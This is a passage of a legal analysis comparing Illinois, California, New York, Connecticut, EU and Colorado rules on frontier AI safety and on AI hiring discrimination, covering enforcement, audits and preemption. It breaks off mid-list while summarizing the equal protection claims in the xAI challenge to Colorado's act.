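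According to Bright Defense's *Illinois AI Hiring Law Takes Effect Without Final Employer Rules* (2026), a compliance company's summary, the draft would have required a notice to list the tool's developer, vendor and product, the personal data it collects, the decisions it influences and a contact for questions. Employers would have had to notify current employees every year and within 30 days of adopting a new system, and to tell applicants through job postings. Ogletree Deakins adds that employers would have had to keep the notices and records of AI use for four years.

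Naming the developer would have helped applicants, because many employers can buy the same model under different product names. Someone rejected for several jobs could have learned whether one system led to all the rejections.

The department withdrew the draft on June 2. In a statement quoted by Ogletree Deakins (2026), it said it needed "continued collaboration with other state agencies", without naming the agencies or the problem. Seyfarth's *Illinois Department of Human Rights Temporarily Withdraws Proposed Rules* (2026) points out that employers must still obey the statute. Bright Defense had found no new draft as of August 22, and none appears to have followed by early December.

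Employers therefore already violate the act if they give no notice, but they cannot be sure how much a notice must say. The statute mentions notice only to "an employee", so without the rules it is doubtful that employers must notify applicants, who are the most likely to be rejected by a screening tool.

### The Civil Rights Safeguard Act

In 2026, the Illinois General Assembly passed a third statute, the *Civil Rights Safeguard Act* (SB 3777), which resolves some of the questions HB 3773 left open. It adds disparate impact to the Human Rights Act for employers, employment agencies and unions. Pritzker signed it on July 31, 2026, and LegiScan's *IL SB3777* (2026) lists its effective date as June 1, 2027. Before the signing, Barnes & Thornburg had expected it to take effect either immediately or on January 1, 2027.

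The new section forbids "criteria or methods" that have a discriminatory effect, but allows employers a business necessity defense like the one in Title VII. The section protects "individuals", so it covers job applicants more clearly than HB 3773, which refers to "employees".

The Illinois test is easier on workers than the federal one in two places:

- Title VII generally makes an applicant identify the particular practice that caused the disparity. Illinois defines criteria or methods to include groups of practices, so an applicant could challenge a résumé score, a game and a recorded interview together.
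- Under Title VII, the employer must have refused to adopt the less discriminatory alternative. Illinois requires only that the alternative could serve the employer's need. In the example of the tool that penalized gaps in employment, the women would not have to show that anyone had offered the operator a better scoring rule before the lawsuit.

It is less clear whether the business necessity defense will also apply to claims under HB 3773. The new section covers methods used in all the employment decisions that the Human Rights Act already regulates, including those made with AI. But it describes when methods are unlawful "under this Section", and HB 3773 is in a different section with no such defense. An applicant could argue that an employer using AI has no defense, while an employer using a paper test does. Courts may hesitate to accept this, because it would penalize an employer for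 replacing a bad paper test with a better automated one.

The Human Rights Act limits the term "civil rights violation" to acts described in a list of sections, and the legislature did not add the new section to that list. A court would probably enforce the new section anyway, because it calls the conduct a civil rights violation, but a defendant may well raise the omission.

Outside employment, the act also bars banks, credit card issuers and public accommodations such as shops and hotels from using methods with a discriminatory effect, unless the methods are necessary for "a substantial, legitimate, nondiscriminatory interest" that no less discriminatory practice could serve. A bank's loan-scoring model could violate this rule, but HB 3773 would not apply to it because that law covers only employment.

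*Illinois Enacts Laws Codifying Disparate Impact and Requiring Jury Duty Pay* (Christlieb, Topic and colleagues, 2026) links the act to the federal retreat from disparate impact. President Trump ordered agencies to reconsider the theory in April 2025, and the EEOC has since declined to investigate charges based on it. The Illinois Department of Human Rights (2026) likewise presented the bill as a response to federal policy changes. Christlieb and colleagues also warn that because the new section covers arrest and conviction records, employers that screen out people with criminal histories may have to rely on the business necessity defense more often.

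The votes suggest that the safety act, SB 315, has broader political support than SB 3777. According to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* (2026), SB 315 passed the House unanimously and the Senate almost unanimously. LegiScan shows that all 34 sponsors of SB 3777 were Democrats, and that it passed the House 72 to 38 and the Senate 41 to 14.

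### How Illinois enforces each law

Enforcement of the safety act depends on what developers tell the state. The emergency management agency and the Attorney General will receive incident reports, risk summaries and audits, and employees can warn them directly. The public will see much less, because SB 315 exempts incident reports, internal-use assessments, auditors' working papers and unredacted audits from the state's Freedom of Information Act. An exemption meant to cover employees' reports cites section 30 of the safety act, but the whistleblower rules are in section 20.

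Under the Human Rights Act, a case usually starts when the person who lost the job files a charge with the Department of Human Rights, which investigates. The deadline for filing is two years. The case can then go to the state's Human Rights Commission or to court, though a worker can also opt out of the investigation early and sue. Taft's *New Illinois Law Restricts Use of AI in Employment Practices* lists actual damages, attorney's fees and civil penalties among the remedies. Illinois does not apply the federal cap of $300,000 per person.

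This system works poorly when applicants cannot see that software treated them unfairly. Bright Defense found no published Illinois decision applying the AI amendment by August 2026, although the law was less than eight months old and such cases take time. Even without a victim's complaint, the department can start a charge itself, and the Attorney General can sue over a pattern or practice of discrimination. But neither gets as steady a supply of information as SB 315 provides. Illinois's Artificial Intelligence Video Interview Act requires yearly reports to the state on applicants' race and ethnicity, but only from employers that rely solely on AI analysis of recorded interviews to decide whom to meet in person. That duty does not cover tools that score résumés or online games.

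If a biased tool cost 300 people $5,000 each, the employer could owe $1.5 million in damages, more than the maximum penalty for a developer's first violation of SB 315. A developer whose model caused a disaster would also face tort claims, but a developer whose violation has not yet hurt anyone would owe only the SB 315 penalty.

### How SB 315 leaves other laws in force

SB 315 has a cumulative clause, under which its duties add to those under other laws, do not relieve anyone of other duties, and "do not limit any rights or remedies under existing law." The clause blocks an argument regulated companies sometimes make, that a detailed new statute replaces older laws on the same subject. A developer that passed its safety audit could not use the result to stop a discrimination charge or a negligence suit. It could still offer the audit as evidence of care, which a jury might find persuasive.

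SB 315 also states that it creates no private right of action. Without that provision, an injured person could ask a court to infer a right to sue. Illinois courts occasionally do this when a statute protects a particular group and would otherwise give its members no adequate remedy, a test the state's supreme court applied in *Fisher v. Lexington Health Care* (1999). The provision leaves decisions about safety penalties to the Attorney General, who can weigh a developer's explanation before suing, but nobody can force the Attorney General to act.

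An injured person may still be able to use a violation of SB 315 as evidence in a negligence suit. In *Kalata v. Anheuser-Busch* (1991), the Illinois Supreme Court treated the violation of a law designed to protect life or property as initial evidence of negligence. If a developer skipped a safeguard in its own framework and deaths followed, the victims' families could therefore sue for negligence and cite the violation. The developer would probably argue that this would in effect create a private right of action. The cumulative clause favors the families because it preserves existing remedies, including negligence claims.

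The bar on private suits does not affect discrimination claims, which applicants bring under the Human Rights Act.

### Could the safety act displace local human rights ordinances?

SB 315's provision on local government is its hardest to interpret. It makes "the regulation of artificial intelligence frontier models" an exclusive power of the state. Davis Wright Tremaine notes that it relies on article VII, section 6(h) of the Illinois Constitution, which lets the legislature take a power away from home rule units. These are the larger cities, including Chicago, Cook County, and towns that have voted for the status. They can otherwise legislate on most local matters without the state's permission.

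Chicago and Cook County have human rights ordinances that forbid employment discrimination, and each has a commission that hears complaints. Suppose the warehouse operator's hiring software runs on a frontier model and rejects an applicant in Chicago because of race. The operator might argue that the city cannot apply its ordinance because doing so would regulate a frontier model.

That argument should fail. The ordinance regulates an employer's decision and applies equally to software, a paper test or a biased manager. If the operator were right, an applicant's local rights would depend on how many operations a developer used in training, which neither the applicant nor the employer is likely to know. The cumulative clause also preserves duties under "other law", which can reasonably be read to include ordinances. The state's Human Rights Act expressly allows local governments to set up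 human rights commissions.

Illinois courts also read limits on home rule narrowly. In *Palm v. 2800 Lake Shore Drive Condominium Association* (2013), the state's supreme court upheld a Chicago ordinance that gave condominium owners easier access to their association's records than state law did. The court held that the legislature must be specific when it takes a power away from a home rule city. SB 315 is specific about frontier models, but it does not mention employment or discrimination.

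SB 315's effect on new local rules aimed at AI is less certain. If Chicago copied New York City and required bias audits of every automated hiring tool, it would be regulating employers, and the ordinance would probably survive. If it instead barred developers from offering any model trained with more than 10^26 operations in the city until they had tested it for racial bias, it would be regulating frontier models, and SB 315 would probably displace the ordinance even though its purpose was equal treatment. An ordinance that covered only employers using frontier models would fall between these two cases. A city can avoid the dispute by regulating hiring decisions without referring to the model used.

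California's legislature avoided most of this uncertainty. SB 53 overrides only local rules, adopted since the start of 2025, that specifically concern how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk. It would not override a Los Angeles ordinance on biased hiring, whatever model the hiring software used. Illinois could have used the same wording, and could still add it with a short amendment.

### California's three sets of rules

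California has separate rules for AI safety, civil rights and privacy. SB 53, the safety law, requires developers to report incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services, and only the Attorney General can seek penalties under it. An applicant can use the civil rights rules to complain to the Civil Rights Department or ask it for permission to sue immediately.

The California Privacy Protection Agency issued the privacy rules. From January 1, 2027, they will cover larger businesses that use personal information and automated technology to replace or substantially replace human judgment in significant decisions about people, including hiring, loans and housing. A business will have to explain the technology before using it, tell people on request how it reached a decision about them, and often let them opt out. The agency and the Attorney General enforce these rules, and a rejected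 applicant cannot sue under them.

One exception in the privacy rules depends on anti-discrimination law. An employer need not offer applicants an opt-out if it uses the tool only to assess their ability to do the job and the tool works for that purpose without unlawfully discriminating. If a tool had an impact ratio of 0.60 that the employer could not justify, the employer could violate the civil rights rules through its decisions and the privacy rules by denying applicants an opt-out. The same impact ratio would not be a violation of SB 53.

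An employer can also avoid the privacy rules' automated-decision duties by giving a recruiter a real role in each decision, because the technology then no longer replaces human judgment. The civil rights rules would still apply, since they also cover systems that only help with a decision. Applicants in California are therefore entitled to less information about tools that influence a recruiter than about tools that replace one. A bill that would have required broader notice reached Governor Newsom in October 2025, but he vetoed it, according to Ogletree Deakins.

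### New York's state and city laws

In New York, the AI safety law, the RAISE Act, is a state law, while Local Law 144, which requires bias audits of hiring tools, applies only in New York City. An employer in Buffalo does not have to audit its hiring software for bias, but the state's Human Rights Law still forbids it to discriminate. Local Law 144 also has a cumulative clause, which preserves applicants' right to sue and the city human rights commission's powers.

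The state's maximum penalties per violation are also much larger than the city's. Under the RAISE Act, the Attorney General can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for a later one, as in Illinois, and an office in the state's Department of Financial Services will oversee developers. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection can fine an employer up to $500 for a first violation of Local Law 144 and up to $1,500 for later ones, though each day of using an unaudited tool is a separate violation.

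The city has enforced its law weakly, which makes the fines matter less. In December 2025, the state comptroller reported in an audit that the department had reviewed 32 companies and found one problem, while the comptroller's staff examined the same companies and found at least 17 possible violations.

The table compares the three states that have a full frontier safety law.

| | California | Illinois | New York |
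|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum safety penalty | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |
| Can a victim sue under the safety law? | No | No | No |
| Can an applicant sue for discrimination? | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Must an outsider audit frontier developers? | No | Yes, from 2028 | No |
| Must an outsider audit hiring tools for bias? | No | No | Only in New York City |

No state requires both safety audits of AI developers and bias audits of hiring software. Illinois will require a developer to pay an outside auditor to check its plans for preventing a disaster, but an Illinois employer can use hiring software that nobody has tested for bias. New York City requires employers to have such software audited for bias, but neither the city nor the state requires an outside audit of developers' safety plans. Illinois could add a similar bias audit requirement without changing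 SB 315.

### Connecticut's single act

Connecticut put provisions on both subjects into one statute, SB 5, in 2026. One part protects people who report dangers at frontier developers, and another deals with automated tools in hiring. Crowell & Moring count California, New York and Illinois, but not Connecticut, as the states behind what they call a national framework for AI safety.

Under the hiring provisions, an employer cannot defend against a discrimination claim by arguing that an automated system made the decision. That argument would usually fail under ordinary discrimination law anyway, but the rule settles the question early in a case and discourages managers from assuming that buying a tool shifts the legal risk away from the employer.

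Under the rule, an applicant must still prove discrimination under the usual tests, and an employer can still argue that its criteria predict good work, so not every disparity is unlawful. The only defense the rule removes is that a machine applied the criteria.

The two parts of SB 5 have little effect on each other. Combining them in one bill may have helped legislators negotiate and vote, but a company still has to check separately whether each part applies to it. Illinois gets much the same result with separate acts, and its legislature can amend one without reopening the other.

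## How the European Union puts both in one regulation

Like Connecticut, the European Union put rules on powerful models and rules on hiring tools into one law, but it linked them more closely. The *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024) is a regulation, so it applies directly in all 27 member states. One set of rules covers the most capable general-purpose models, and another covers high-risk uses of AI, including recruitment. Neither set contains a general ban on discrimination, which comes from separate equality laws that apply to the same tools.

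### The rules for powerful models

Articles 51 to 55 of the AI Act deal with general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk". The law presumes that a model poses this risk if its training used more than 10^25 operations, and it sets no revenue threshold. OpenAI's GPT-4 is above the EU's training threshold but at about a fifth of the US one.

According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the Commission, which is the EU's executive, can also place a model below 10^25 in this category, based on the model's test results or number of business users, for example. A developer whose model is above the threshold can argue that it is not capable enough to belong there. This flexibility partly solves the problem Anthropic raised about efficient models that stay under a compute threshold.

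Developers of general-purpose models must keep technical documentation and tell companies that build on the models what they can and cannot do. Open-source developers are exempt from some of these duties unless their models pose systemic risk. Developers of systemic-risk models must also evaluate them, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft and attack.

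The Commission enforces these duties through its AI Office and can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with €20 billion in revenue, the maximum is €600 million, while the highest penalty for one violation in Illinois is $3 million.

### The rules for hiring tools

Annex III of the Act lists high-risk uses, including targeting job advertisements, filtering applications and evaluating candidates, whatever the size of the underlying model. The Act exempts tools that only do narrow or preparatory work, such as converting résumés to a common format, but never tools that profile people. Scoring applicants from their personal data will usually count as profiling.

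A company that sells such a tool, which the Act calls a provider, must manage the tool's risks, check its data for bias, write technical documentation and design the tool so that people can oversee it. The provider then assesses its own compliance, because the Act doesn't require an outside auditor to check a hiring tool. It must also register the tool in an EU database and add the CE marking, the symbol found on toys and electrical goods.

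The employer must follow the vendor's instructions, have competent staff oversee the tool and keep its logs for at least six months. It must also tell applicants that it uses the tool to make or help make decisions about them. National market surveillance authorities, the agencies that police product rules, enforce these duties. The maximum fine is again 3% of revenue or €15 million.

If one company or corporate group makes both the model and the hiring tool, the AI Office supervises the tool as well as the model. National authorities still supervise unrelated employers that buy the tool.

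An employer can also become a provider without meaning to. If it sets up a general chatbot to rank applicants, it turns the chatbot into a high-risk system and takes on the vendor's duties. The chatbot's maker must normally help the employer meet them. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), a set of amendments known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, specifies that this help includes providing documentation, disclosing known limitations and giving access for testing. But the maker does not have to help if it has clearly stated that customers may not turn its system into a high-risk one.

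### Why a breach of the Act is not discrimination

The ban on discrimination at work comes mainly from three EU directives, which set results that each member state must achieve through its own law. One from 2000 covers race and ethnic origin, and another from the same year covers religion or belief, disability, age and sexual orientation. A 2006 directive covers sex.

The directives forbid direct discrimination, which is close to disparate treatment in the United States, and indirect discrimination, which is close to disparate impact. An employer can justify a neutral rule that disadvantages a group only if the rule has a legitimate aim and is an appropriate and necessary way to achieve it. The directives set no minimum impact ratio.

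The AI Act has no test of this kind and gives a rejected applicant no compensation. Existing rights and remedies remain "unaffected and fully applicable", according to the Act's recitals, the explanatory statements at the start of an EU law. A vendor can therefore break the Act by badly documenting a tool that treats everyone fairly, and a tool can still discriminate even if its documentation is flawless.

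A regulator checking compliance with the Act examines how the vendor built the tool, while a court hearing a discrimination claim examines what happened to particular applicants and whether the employer can justify it. An employer might be able to justify using a tool that scores fluency in German for a call center in Hamburg but not for a warehouse, so the vendor cannot settle whether its use is justified before selling it.

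### Three treaty provisions

The division also reflects the powers the EU treaties give the legislature. The AI Act and the equality directives rest on different articles of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union (TFEU), while the right to non-discrimination is in the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights.

| | Article 114 TFEU | Article 19 TFEU | Article 21 of the Charter |
|---|---|---|---|
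| What does it provide? | Power to harmonize national rules for the internal market | Power to combat discrimination on six grounds | A right not to suffer discrimination |
| What does a new law need? | A qualified majority of member states and Parliament's approval | Every member state's agreement and Parliament's consent | Not applicable, as it gives no power to legislate |
| Main example | AI Act | The two directives of 2000, adopted under an earlier version of the article | Courts apply it when they interpret EU law |

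The directive on sex discrimination is based on a separate article about equal treatment at work. The AI Act also relies on Article 16, which concerns personal data, for a few rules on police use of AI.

The difference in voting rules greatly affects how easily laws pass. In 2008 the Commission proposed extending protection against discrimination by religion, disability, age and sexual orientation to areas such as housing. More than 15 years later, member states still had not reached the unanimity that Article 19 requires. Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states, passed the AI Act about three years after the Commission proposed it.

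Article 114 also limits the EU to rules that improve the internal market. In *Germany v Parliament and Council* (2000), the EU's Court of Justice struck down a broad ban on tobacco advertising because parts of it did not. The AI Act therefore needed a real connection to trade, and uniform conditions for selling AI systems provide one. This helps explain why the EU wrote rules for products and sellers, although it also wanted to protect fundamental rights.

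Article 21 of the Charter can give people rights against private employers, even though it stands outside the legislative process. In *Egenberger* (2018), a woman with no religious affiliation applied for a job at a German Protestant organization that required church membership. The Court of Justice held that she could rely on the Charter's ban on religious discrimination even though the employer was private, because EU law already covered the dispute. The Fourteenth Amendment gives a US applicant no such right against a private company.

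### Can discrimination be a systemic risk?

The regulation's definition of systemic risk includes negative effects on fundamental rights, as well as on public health, safety, public security and society as a whole. A biased model could therefore pose a systemic risk, whereas the US state definition of catastrophic risk does not cover bias.

But the risk must also be specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models, significantly affect the EU market and be able to spread at scale through the companies that build on the model. A developer could argue that bias is not specific to those capabilities, since a small model or a spreadsheet can discriminate too. The best counterargument is that only a very capable general-purpose model is likely to be built into hundreds of vendors' hiring tools. The pymetrics study shows how a shared system can spread a problem, but it does not show that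 advanced capabilities caused the problem.

The Commission published the *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* in July 2025. The code is voluntary, and a developer can sign it to help show that it complies with the Act. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic signed, but Meta refused.

Signatories must always assess four risks:

- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons
- loss of control over a model
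- cyberattacks
- harmful manipulation of people

The first three risks on the list closely match those in the US state laws. Discrimination is not on the list, although the first draft of the code, in November 2024, included large-scale discrimination. Signatories must also look for other systemic risks, including risks to fundamental rights, and assess any they identify. A developer that examines bias and reasonably concludes that it is not a systemic risk does not have to assess it further, but it must carry out the full assessment for weapons.

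The code therefore gives the AI Office a basis for asking what a developer did about discrimination, but a much weaker one than it gives for asking about weapons. One argument for the code's emphasis on rare disasters is that no other EU law addresses them as directly. The emphasis is harder to defend as a reading of the definition, which gives fundamental rights the same status as public safety.

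### Testing for bias with sensitive data

The Act's rules on data contain its most direct link to equality law. A vendor must examine the data used to train and test a high-risk tool for biases likely to lead to illegal discrimination, and take steps to prevent them. To compare results by ethnic origin, the vendor needs to know or estimate the ethnic origin of the people in the data, but EU data protection law generally forbids companies to process such information. The same restriction covers religion, health and sexual orientation, but not sex or age.

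The Act makes an exception for vendors of high-risk tools, who may use sensitive data to detect and correct bias if doing so is strictly necessary and no other data, including artificial data, would work. They must secure the data, limit who can see it, keep it from other parties, and delete it once they have corrected the bias. In 2026 the European Union extended this permission to employers and other deployers, and to developers of general-purpose models, but did not require any of them to test for bias.

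These safeguards protect applicants' privacy but make enforcement somewhat harder. On a strict reading, an employer that cannot pass the data to anyone else may be unable to hire the kind of outside auditor New York City requires. Once a vendor deletes the data, nobody can repeat its calculations. The vendor must keep a record of why it needed the data, but this requirement does not cover the results for each group.

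### Who must assess fundamental rights?

Article 27 requires some deployers to carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment before they first use a high-risk tool. They must describe who the tool will affect, how it could harm them, how staff will oversee it and what they will do if something goes wrong. They then send the results to the market surveillance authority.

Public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and companies that use AI to assess people's creditworthiness or to price life and health insurance must do this assessment. Most private employers are therefore not covered. For example, a public hospital that uses AI to screen applicants for nursing jobs must do the assessment, but a private warehouse operator using the same tool only has to do a data protection impact assessment, which another law often requires. The Omnibus lets deployers reuse parts of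 the data protection assessment and requires the AI Office to produce a questionnaire for them.

The exemption saves employers work, but it leaves a gap in the part of the Act closest to equality law. A warehouse operator knows who will apply for its jobs and the vendor does not, but Article 27 does not require the operator to consider those applicants.

### How equality bodies get documents

Each member state has at least one equality body, a public institution that promotes equal treatment and helps victims of discrimination. Article 77 gives such bodies access to documents that companies create under the Act. Digital Austria's government guide *Artificial Intelligence* explains that a body qualifies only if national law already empowers it to supervise or enforce fundamental rights. An equality body that can only give advice may not qualify.

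Under the original text, an equality body could request documents itself and then inform the market surveillance authority. Under the Omnibus, it instead asks the authority, which must obtain the documents from the vendor or employer if necessary and supply them without undue delay. This adds a step, but it obliges an agency with inspection powers to help. Equality bodies keep any power they have under other laws to approach companies directly.

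If the documents are not enough to show whether a violation occurred, the equality body can ask the authority to organize a technical test of the tool, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 77*. A test could be more useful than the documents because it could show how the tool scores similar applicants from different groups. The body must keep what it receives confidential, so it may not be able to share everything with the person who complained.

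Article 77 probably does not cover a developer's assessment of systemic risk, because the developer sends that assessment to the AI Office and the article gives access through market surveillance authorities. An equality body investigating a hiring tool could therefore see the vendor's documentation but might not see what the developer knew about bias in the model.

Incident reporting also links AI safety regulation to anti-discrimination law. In Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the law, the definition of a "serious incident" includes a breach of EU law protecting fundamental rights, as well as a death or major property damage. A vendor that learns its high-risk tool caused unlawful discrimination must report it, and the authority must then inform the equality body. But a vendor may insist that no breach has occurred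 until a court finds one.

### One hiring tool under both sets of rules

Suppose a developer trains a model with 5 × 10^25 operations. A vendor in Dublin uses it to build a résumé screener, and a private warehouse operator in Rotterdam buys the screener in 2028. The screener advances 30% of applicants of Dutch descent and 18% of applicants of Moroccan descent, so the impact ratio is 0.60.

| | Role | Main duties | Who enforces them? |
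|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Provider of a systemic-risk model | Assess systemic risks, give the vendor technical information | AI Office |
| Vendor | Provider of a high-risk tool | Check for bias, document and register the tool | National authority |
| Warehouse operator | Deployer and employer | Oversee the tool, keep logs, inform applicants, not discriminate | National authority for the Act; courts and, in some countries, the equality body for discrimination |

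Under Commission guidelines from 2025, the vendor would generally become a provider of the model only if adapting it used more than a third of the computing power that went into the original. The developer and vendor must still agree in writing on the information and technical access that the vendor needs to comply.

A rejected applicant first learns from the operator that it used an AI tool. If the decision significantly affects her, Article 86 entitles her to a clear explanation of the tool's role and the main elements of the decision. The explanation may show that the tool took off points for long commutes, but it probably won't include the selection rates for other applicants.

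She needs the equality body to obtain the vendor's bias tests and the operator's logs, which it can request from the market surveillance authority. If the documents show a consistent gap, she can bring a claim for indirect discrimination. Under the equality directives, a claimant only has to establish facts that suggest discrimination. The employer must then prove that it did not discriminate, or that the rule was justified. A ratio of 0.60 based on 1,500 applicants would be strong evidence, though a national court would decide whether it was enough.

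The operator might answer that people with long commutes resign sooner. It would have to show that this is true of its own workers, and that it could not achieve the same aim with a less harmful rule. The CE marking would not help it much, because the vendor's compliance with the Act does not show that the operator needed to score commutes.

The two proceedings could end differently. The authority might find that the vendor tested properly and close its case, while the court orders the operator to pay compensation. Or the authority might fine the vendor for poor testing, while the applicant loses in court because the operator proves it needed the rule.

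### When the rules apply

This example takes place in 2028 because most of the duties on hiring tools do not yet apply. They were due to start in August 2026, but the Omnibus postponed them by 16 months. The dates now in force are:

| Rules | Start date |
|---|---|
| Original bans on certain AI practices | February 2, 2025 |
| Duties for general-purpose models | August 2, 2025, with Commission enforcement from August 2, 2026 |
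| The same duties for models on the market before August 2, 2025 | August 2, 2027 |
| High-risk uses in Annex III, including recruitment | December 2, 2027 |
| High-risk AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | August 2, 2028 |
| Older high-risk systems intended for public authorities | August 2, 2030 |

Since February 2025, one of the bans has prohibited employers from using AI to infer emotions from an applicant's face or voice, except for medical or safety reasons. The equality directives have applied throughout, so the delay does not make biased software lawful.

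The delay happened mainly because technical standards were late. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, records that Europe's standards organizations missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026 they had published one of the standards for high-risk systems, on quality management. Raposo (2026), a legal scholar who had criticized the Act for demanding too much of high-risk systems, calls the amendments "more cosmetic than real" in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*. She argues that the EU has mostly given itself more time.

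The exemption for older tools may matter more than the delay. The high-risk rules will not apply to a tool that was on the EU market before December 2, 2027, unless its design changes significantly afterward. The recitals extend this to later copies of the same type and model. A vendor could therefore start selling a résumé screener in November 2027 and keep selling it to private employers for years without testing it for bias under the Act. Frequent software changes limit the exemption, but it is unclear whether retraining a model on new data would count as a significant design change.

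### Do product-safety methods suit equality?

Critics of the Act's design argue that methods developed for toys and machinery work poorly for discrimination. A toaster with a faulty wire is dangerous in every kitchen, so the manufacturer can find the fault before selling the toaster. A hiring tool's effect depends on the job and on who applies, so a vendor's overall results can hide discrimination in particular cases. The Act requires vendors to monitor their tools after sale, which should help, but vendors will depend on employers for much of the data.

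A vendor that follows an official technical standard is presumed to comply with the part of the Act that the standard covers. This raises a related problem, because a standard on bias might have to specify how large a disparity is acceptable, a question that equality law leaves to courts.

In *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making*, a study for the Council of Europe written before the Act existed, Zuiderveen Borgesius (2018) argued that uses of AI are too varied for one set of rules. He illustrated how discrimination can enter a hiring tool even when its data are accurate. A company might define a good employee as one who is rarely late. If people with an immigrant background tend to live farther from work and depend on unreliable transport, that definition puts them at a disadvantage. The Act's data rules cover design choices, so a vendor should examine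 this one, though that depends on its staff recognizing that punctuality could be a problem.

Supporters can answer that the AI Act produces evidence that victims of discrimination have lacked. In *Meister* (2012), a German company twice rejected a Russian-born software developer for a job without interviewing her. She suspected discrimination by sex, age and ethnic origin, but did not know whether the company had hired someone else. The Court of Justice held that she had no right to that information, although a national court could hold the company's refusal to disclose anything against it. Under the AI Act, an applicant rejected with the help of an AI tool could get an explanation, and an equality body could get the tool's documentation.

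This is a good reply to the claim that product rules do nothing for equality, but a weaker defense of the whole system, because the applicant does not receive the technical documents herself. In 2022 the Commission proposed a directive that would have let courts order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk AI in compensation claims, but in 2025 it announced that it was withdrawing the proposal. How much the Act helps victims will therefore depend largely on whether equality bodies have the staff and money to request documents, understand them and bring cases.

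## Colorado's attempt to prevent discrimination through risk management

The EU requires vendors to check hiring tools for bias but leaves the ban on discrimination to separate laws. Colorado's 2024 act, SB 24-205, pursued the aim of anti-discrimination law with methods common in safety regulation, such as risk management programs, impact assessments and reports to the state. The AI company xAI and the US Justice Department challenged the act in court in April 2026, and the legislature replaced it a month later, before Colorado had enforced it.

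### What the 2024 act required

The act covered AI systems that make, or are a substantial factor in making, important decisions about Colorado residents in areas such as jobs, loans, housing, health care and insurance. It had no compute threshold, so it could apply to a small résumé screener as well as to a frontier model.

The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 24-205* (2024) defined algorithmic discrimination as "unlawful differential treatment or impact" that results from the use of AI and disfavors people because of a protected trait. The definition covered both disparate treatment and disparate impact. Its list of protected traits was longer than Title VII's and included genetic information, reproductive health and limited proficiency in English.

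Developers and deployers had to use reasonable care to protect people from known or reasonably foreseeable risks of algorithmic discrimination. Reasonable care is the usual standard in negligence law. A company violates it by being less careful than a sensible company would be, so a discriminatory result does not by itself prove a violation.

The act counted a vendor that builds a hiring tool as a developer. The vendor would have had to tell employers what kind of data it used for training, how it had tested the tool for discrimination and what limitations it knew of. A Denver warehouse operator that bought the tool would have had to:

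- run a risk management program, judged against a recognized standard such as the federal AI Risk Management Framework
- complete an impact assessment every year and within 90 days of a substantial change to the tool
- check every year that the tool was not causing discrimination
- tell applicants about the tool before using it to make a decision
- give rejected applicants the main reasons, a chance to correct wrong data and an appeal, with human review if technically feasible

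Employers with fewer than 50 full-time employees could avoid the first three duties if they used the tool as the vendor intended, did not train it on their own data and met a few other conditions.

If the attorney general sued a company that met these requirements, the court would presume that the company had used reasonable care unless the state proved otherwise. A company could also defend itself by showing that it had found and fixed the violation and followed a recognized risk framework. Neither protection applied in lawsuits under other laws, so neither could have blocked a rejected applicant's Title VII claim. This limit answers one of Kaminski's main worries about risk regulation, that it may replace individual rights.

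### How its methods compared with those of safety law

| | Illinois frontier safety act | Colorado's 2024 act |
|---|---|---|
| Written plan | Published safety framework | Risk program, with a public summary |
| Assessment | Catastrophic risk, summarized in public reports | Discrimination risk, not public |
| Report to the state | Critical safety incidents, within 72 hours | Discrimination, within 90 days |
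| Outside audit | Yes, from 2028 | No |
| Duty to reduce the risk | Follow the company's own framework | Use reasonable care |
| Who enforces it? | Attorney General | Attorney general |

Colorado's act was stricter than Illinois's in that a company could have violated it by having an unreasonable plan, whereas an Illinois developer mainly has to follow the plan it wrote. But the act did not specify how to measure discrimination. In an impact assessment, a company had to analyze foreseeable risks and list "any metrics" it had used, so an employer could arguably have completed one without calculating any selection rates. New York City's audit rule is much more specific about measurement, although it does not require an employer to act on the result.

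The reporting duty shows a deeper problem with using safety methods against discrimination. A frontier developer can usually recognize a reportable incident from facts, such as an injury after a loss of control. Under Colorado's act, an employer had to report once it discovered that its tool had caused algorithmic discrimination, which was unlawful by definition. If the Denver operator found an impact ratio of 0.60, it would first have had to decide whether it could justify the tool as necessary for its business, a question courts normally decide at the end of a disparate impact case. An employer would have had a strong reason to conclude that its conduct was legal and report nothing.

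### The road to the lawsuit

Governor Jared Polis signed the act in May 2024 with reservations. One was that discrimination laws generally focus on intentional conduct, while this one regulated results regardless of intent. His description leaves out disparate impact law, which dates back to *Griggs*. In August 2025, Attorney General Phil Weiser called the act "really problematic". The legislature moved the act's start date from February 1 to June 30, 2026, but could not agree on other changes.

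On April 9, 2026, xAI sued Weiser in federal court in Denver. Its *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026) challenged the act under the First Amendment, the Commerce Clause, and the Fourteenth Amendment's guarantees of due process and equal protection. The company argued that the act covered its chatbot, Grok, because customers can use it to screen résumés or process mortgage applications. Violations could cost $20,000 each.

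The Justice Department joined the case on xAI's side on April 24. The Civil Rights Act of 1964 entitles the federal government to intervene in an equal protection case that the US attorney general certifies as important. In its press release, the Justice Department (2026) accused Colorado of forcing companies to "infect their products with woke DEI ideology", referring to diversity, equity and inclusion. According to Bloomberg Government's *Colorado AI Bias Law Paused as Musk's xAI Seeks Injunction*, the intervention was the Trump administration's first move in court against state AI regulation. It followed a December 2025 executive order that criticized the Colorado act.

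### The equal protection argument

Cooper, Weaver and colleagues (2026), in *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act*, divide the federal case into two claims: that the act compels discrimination and that it authorizes discrimination. The first claim has four steps:

1. The act penalizes companies when their AI produces different results for different groups.
2. Companies can avoid those differences only by taking race or sex into account.
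3. A state that makes companies do this must meet the strictest constitutional test.
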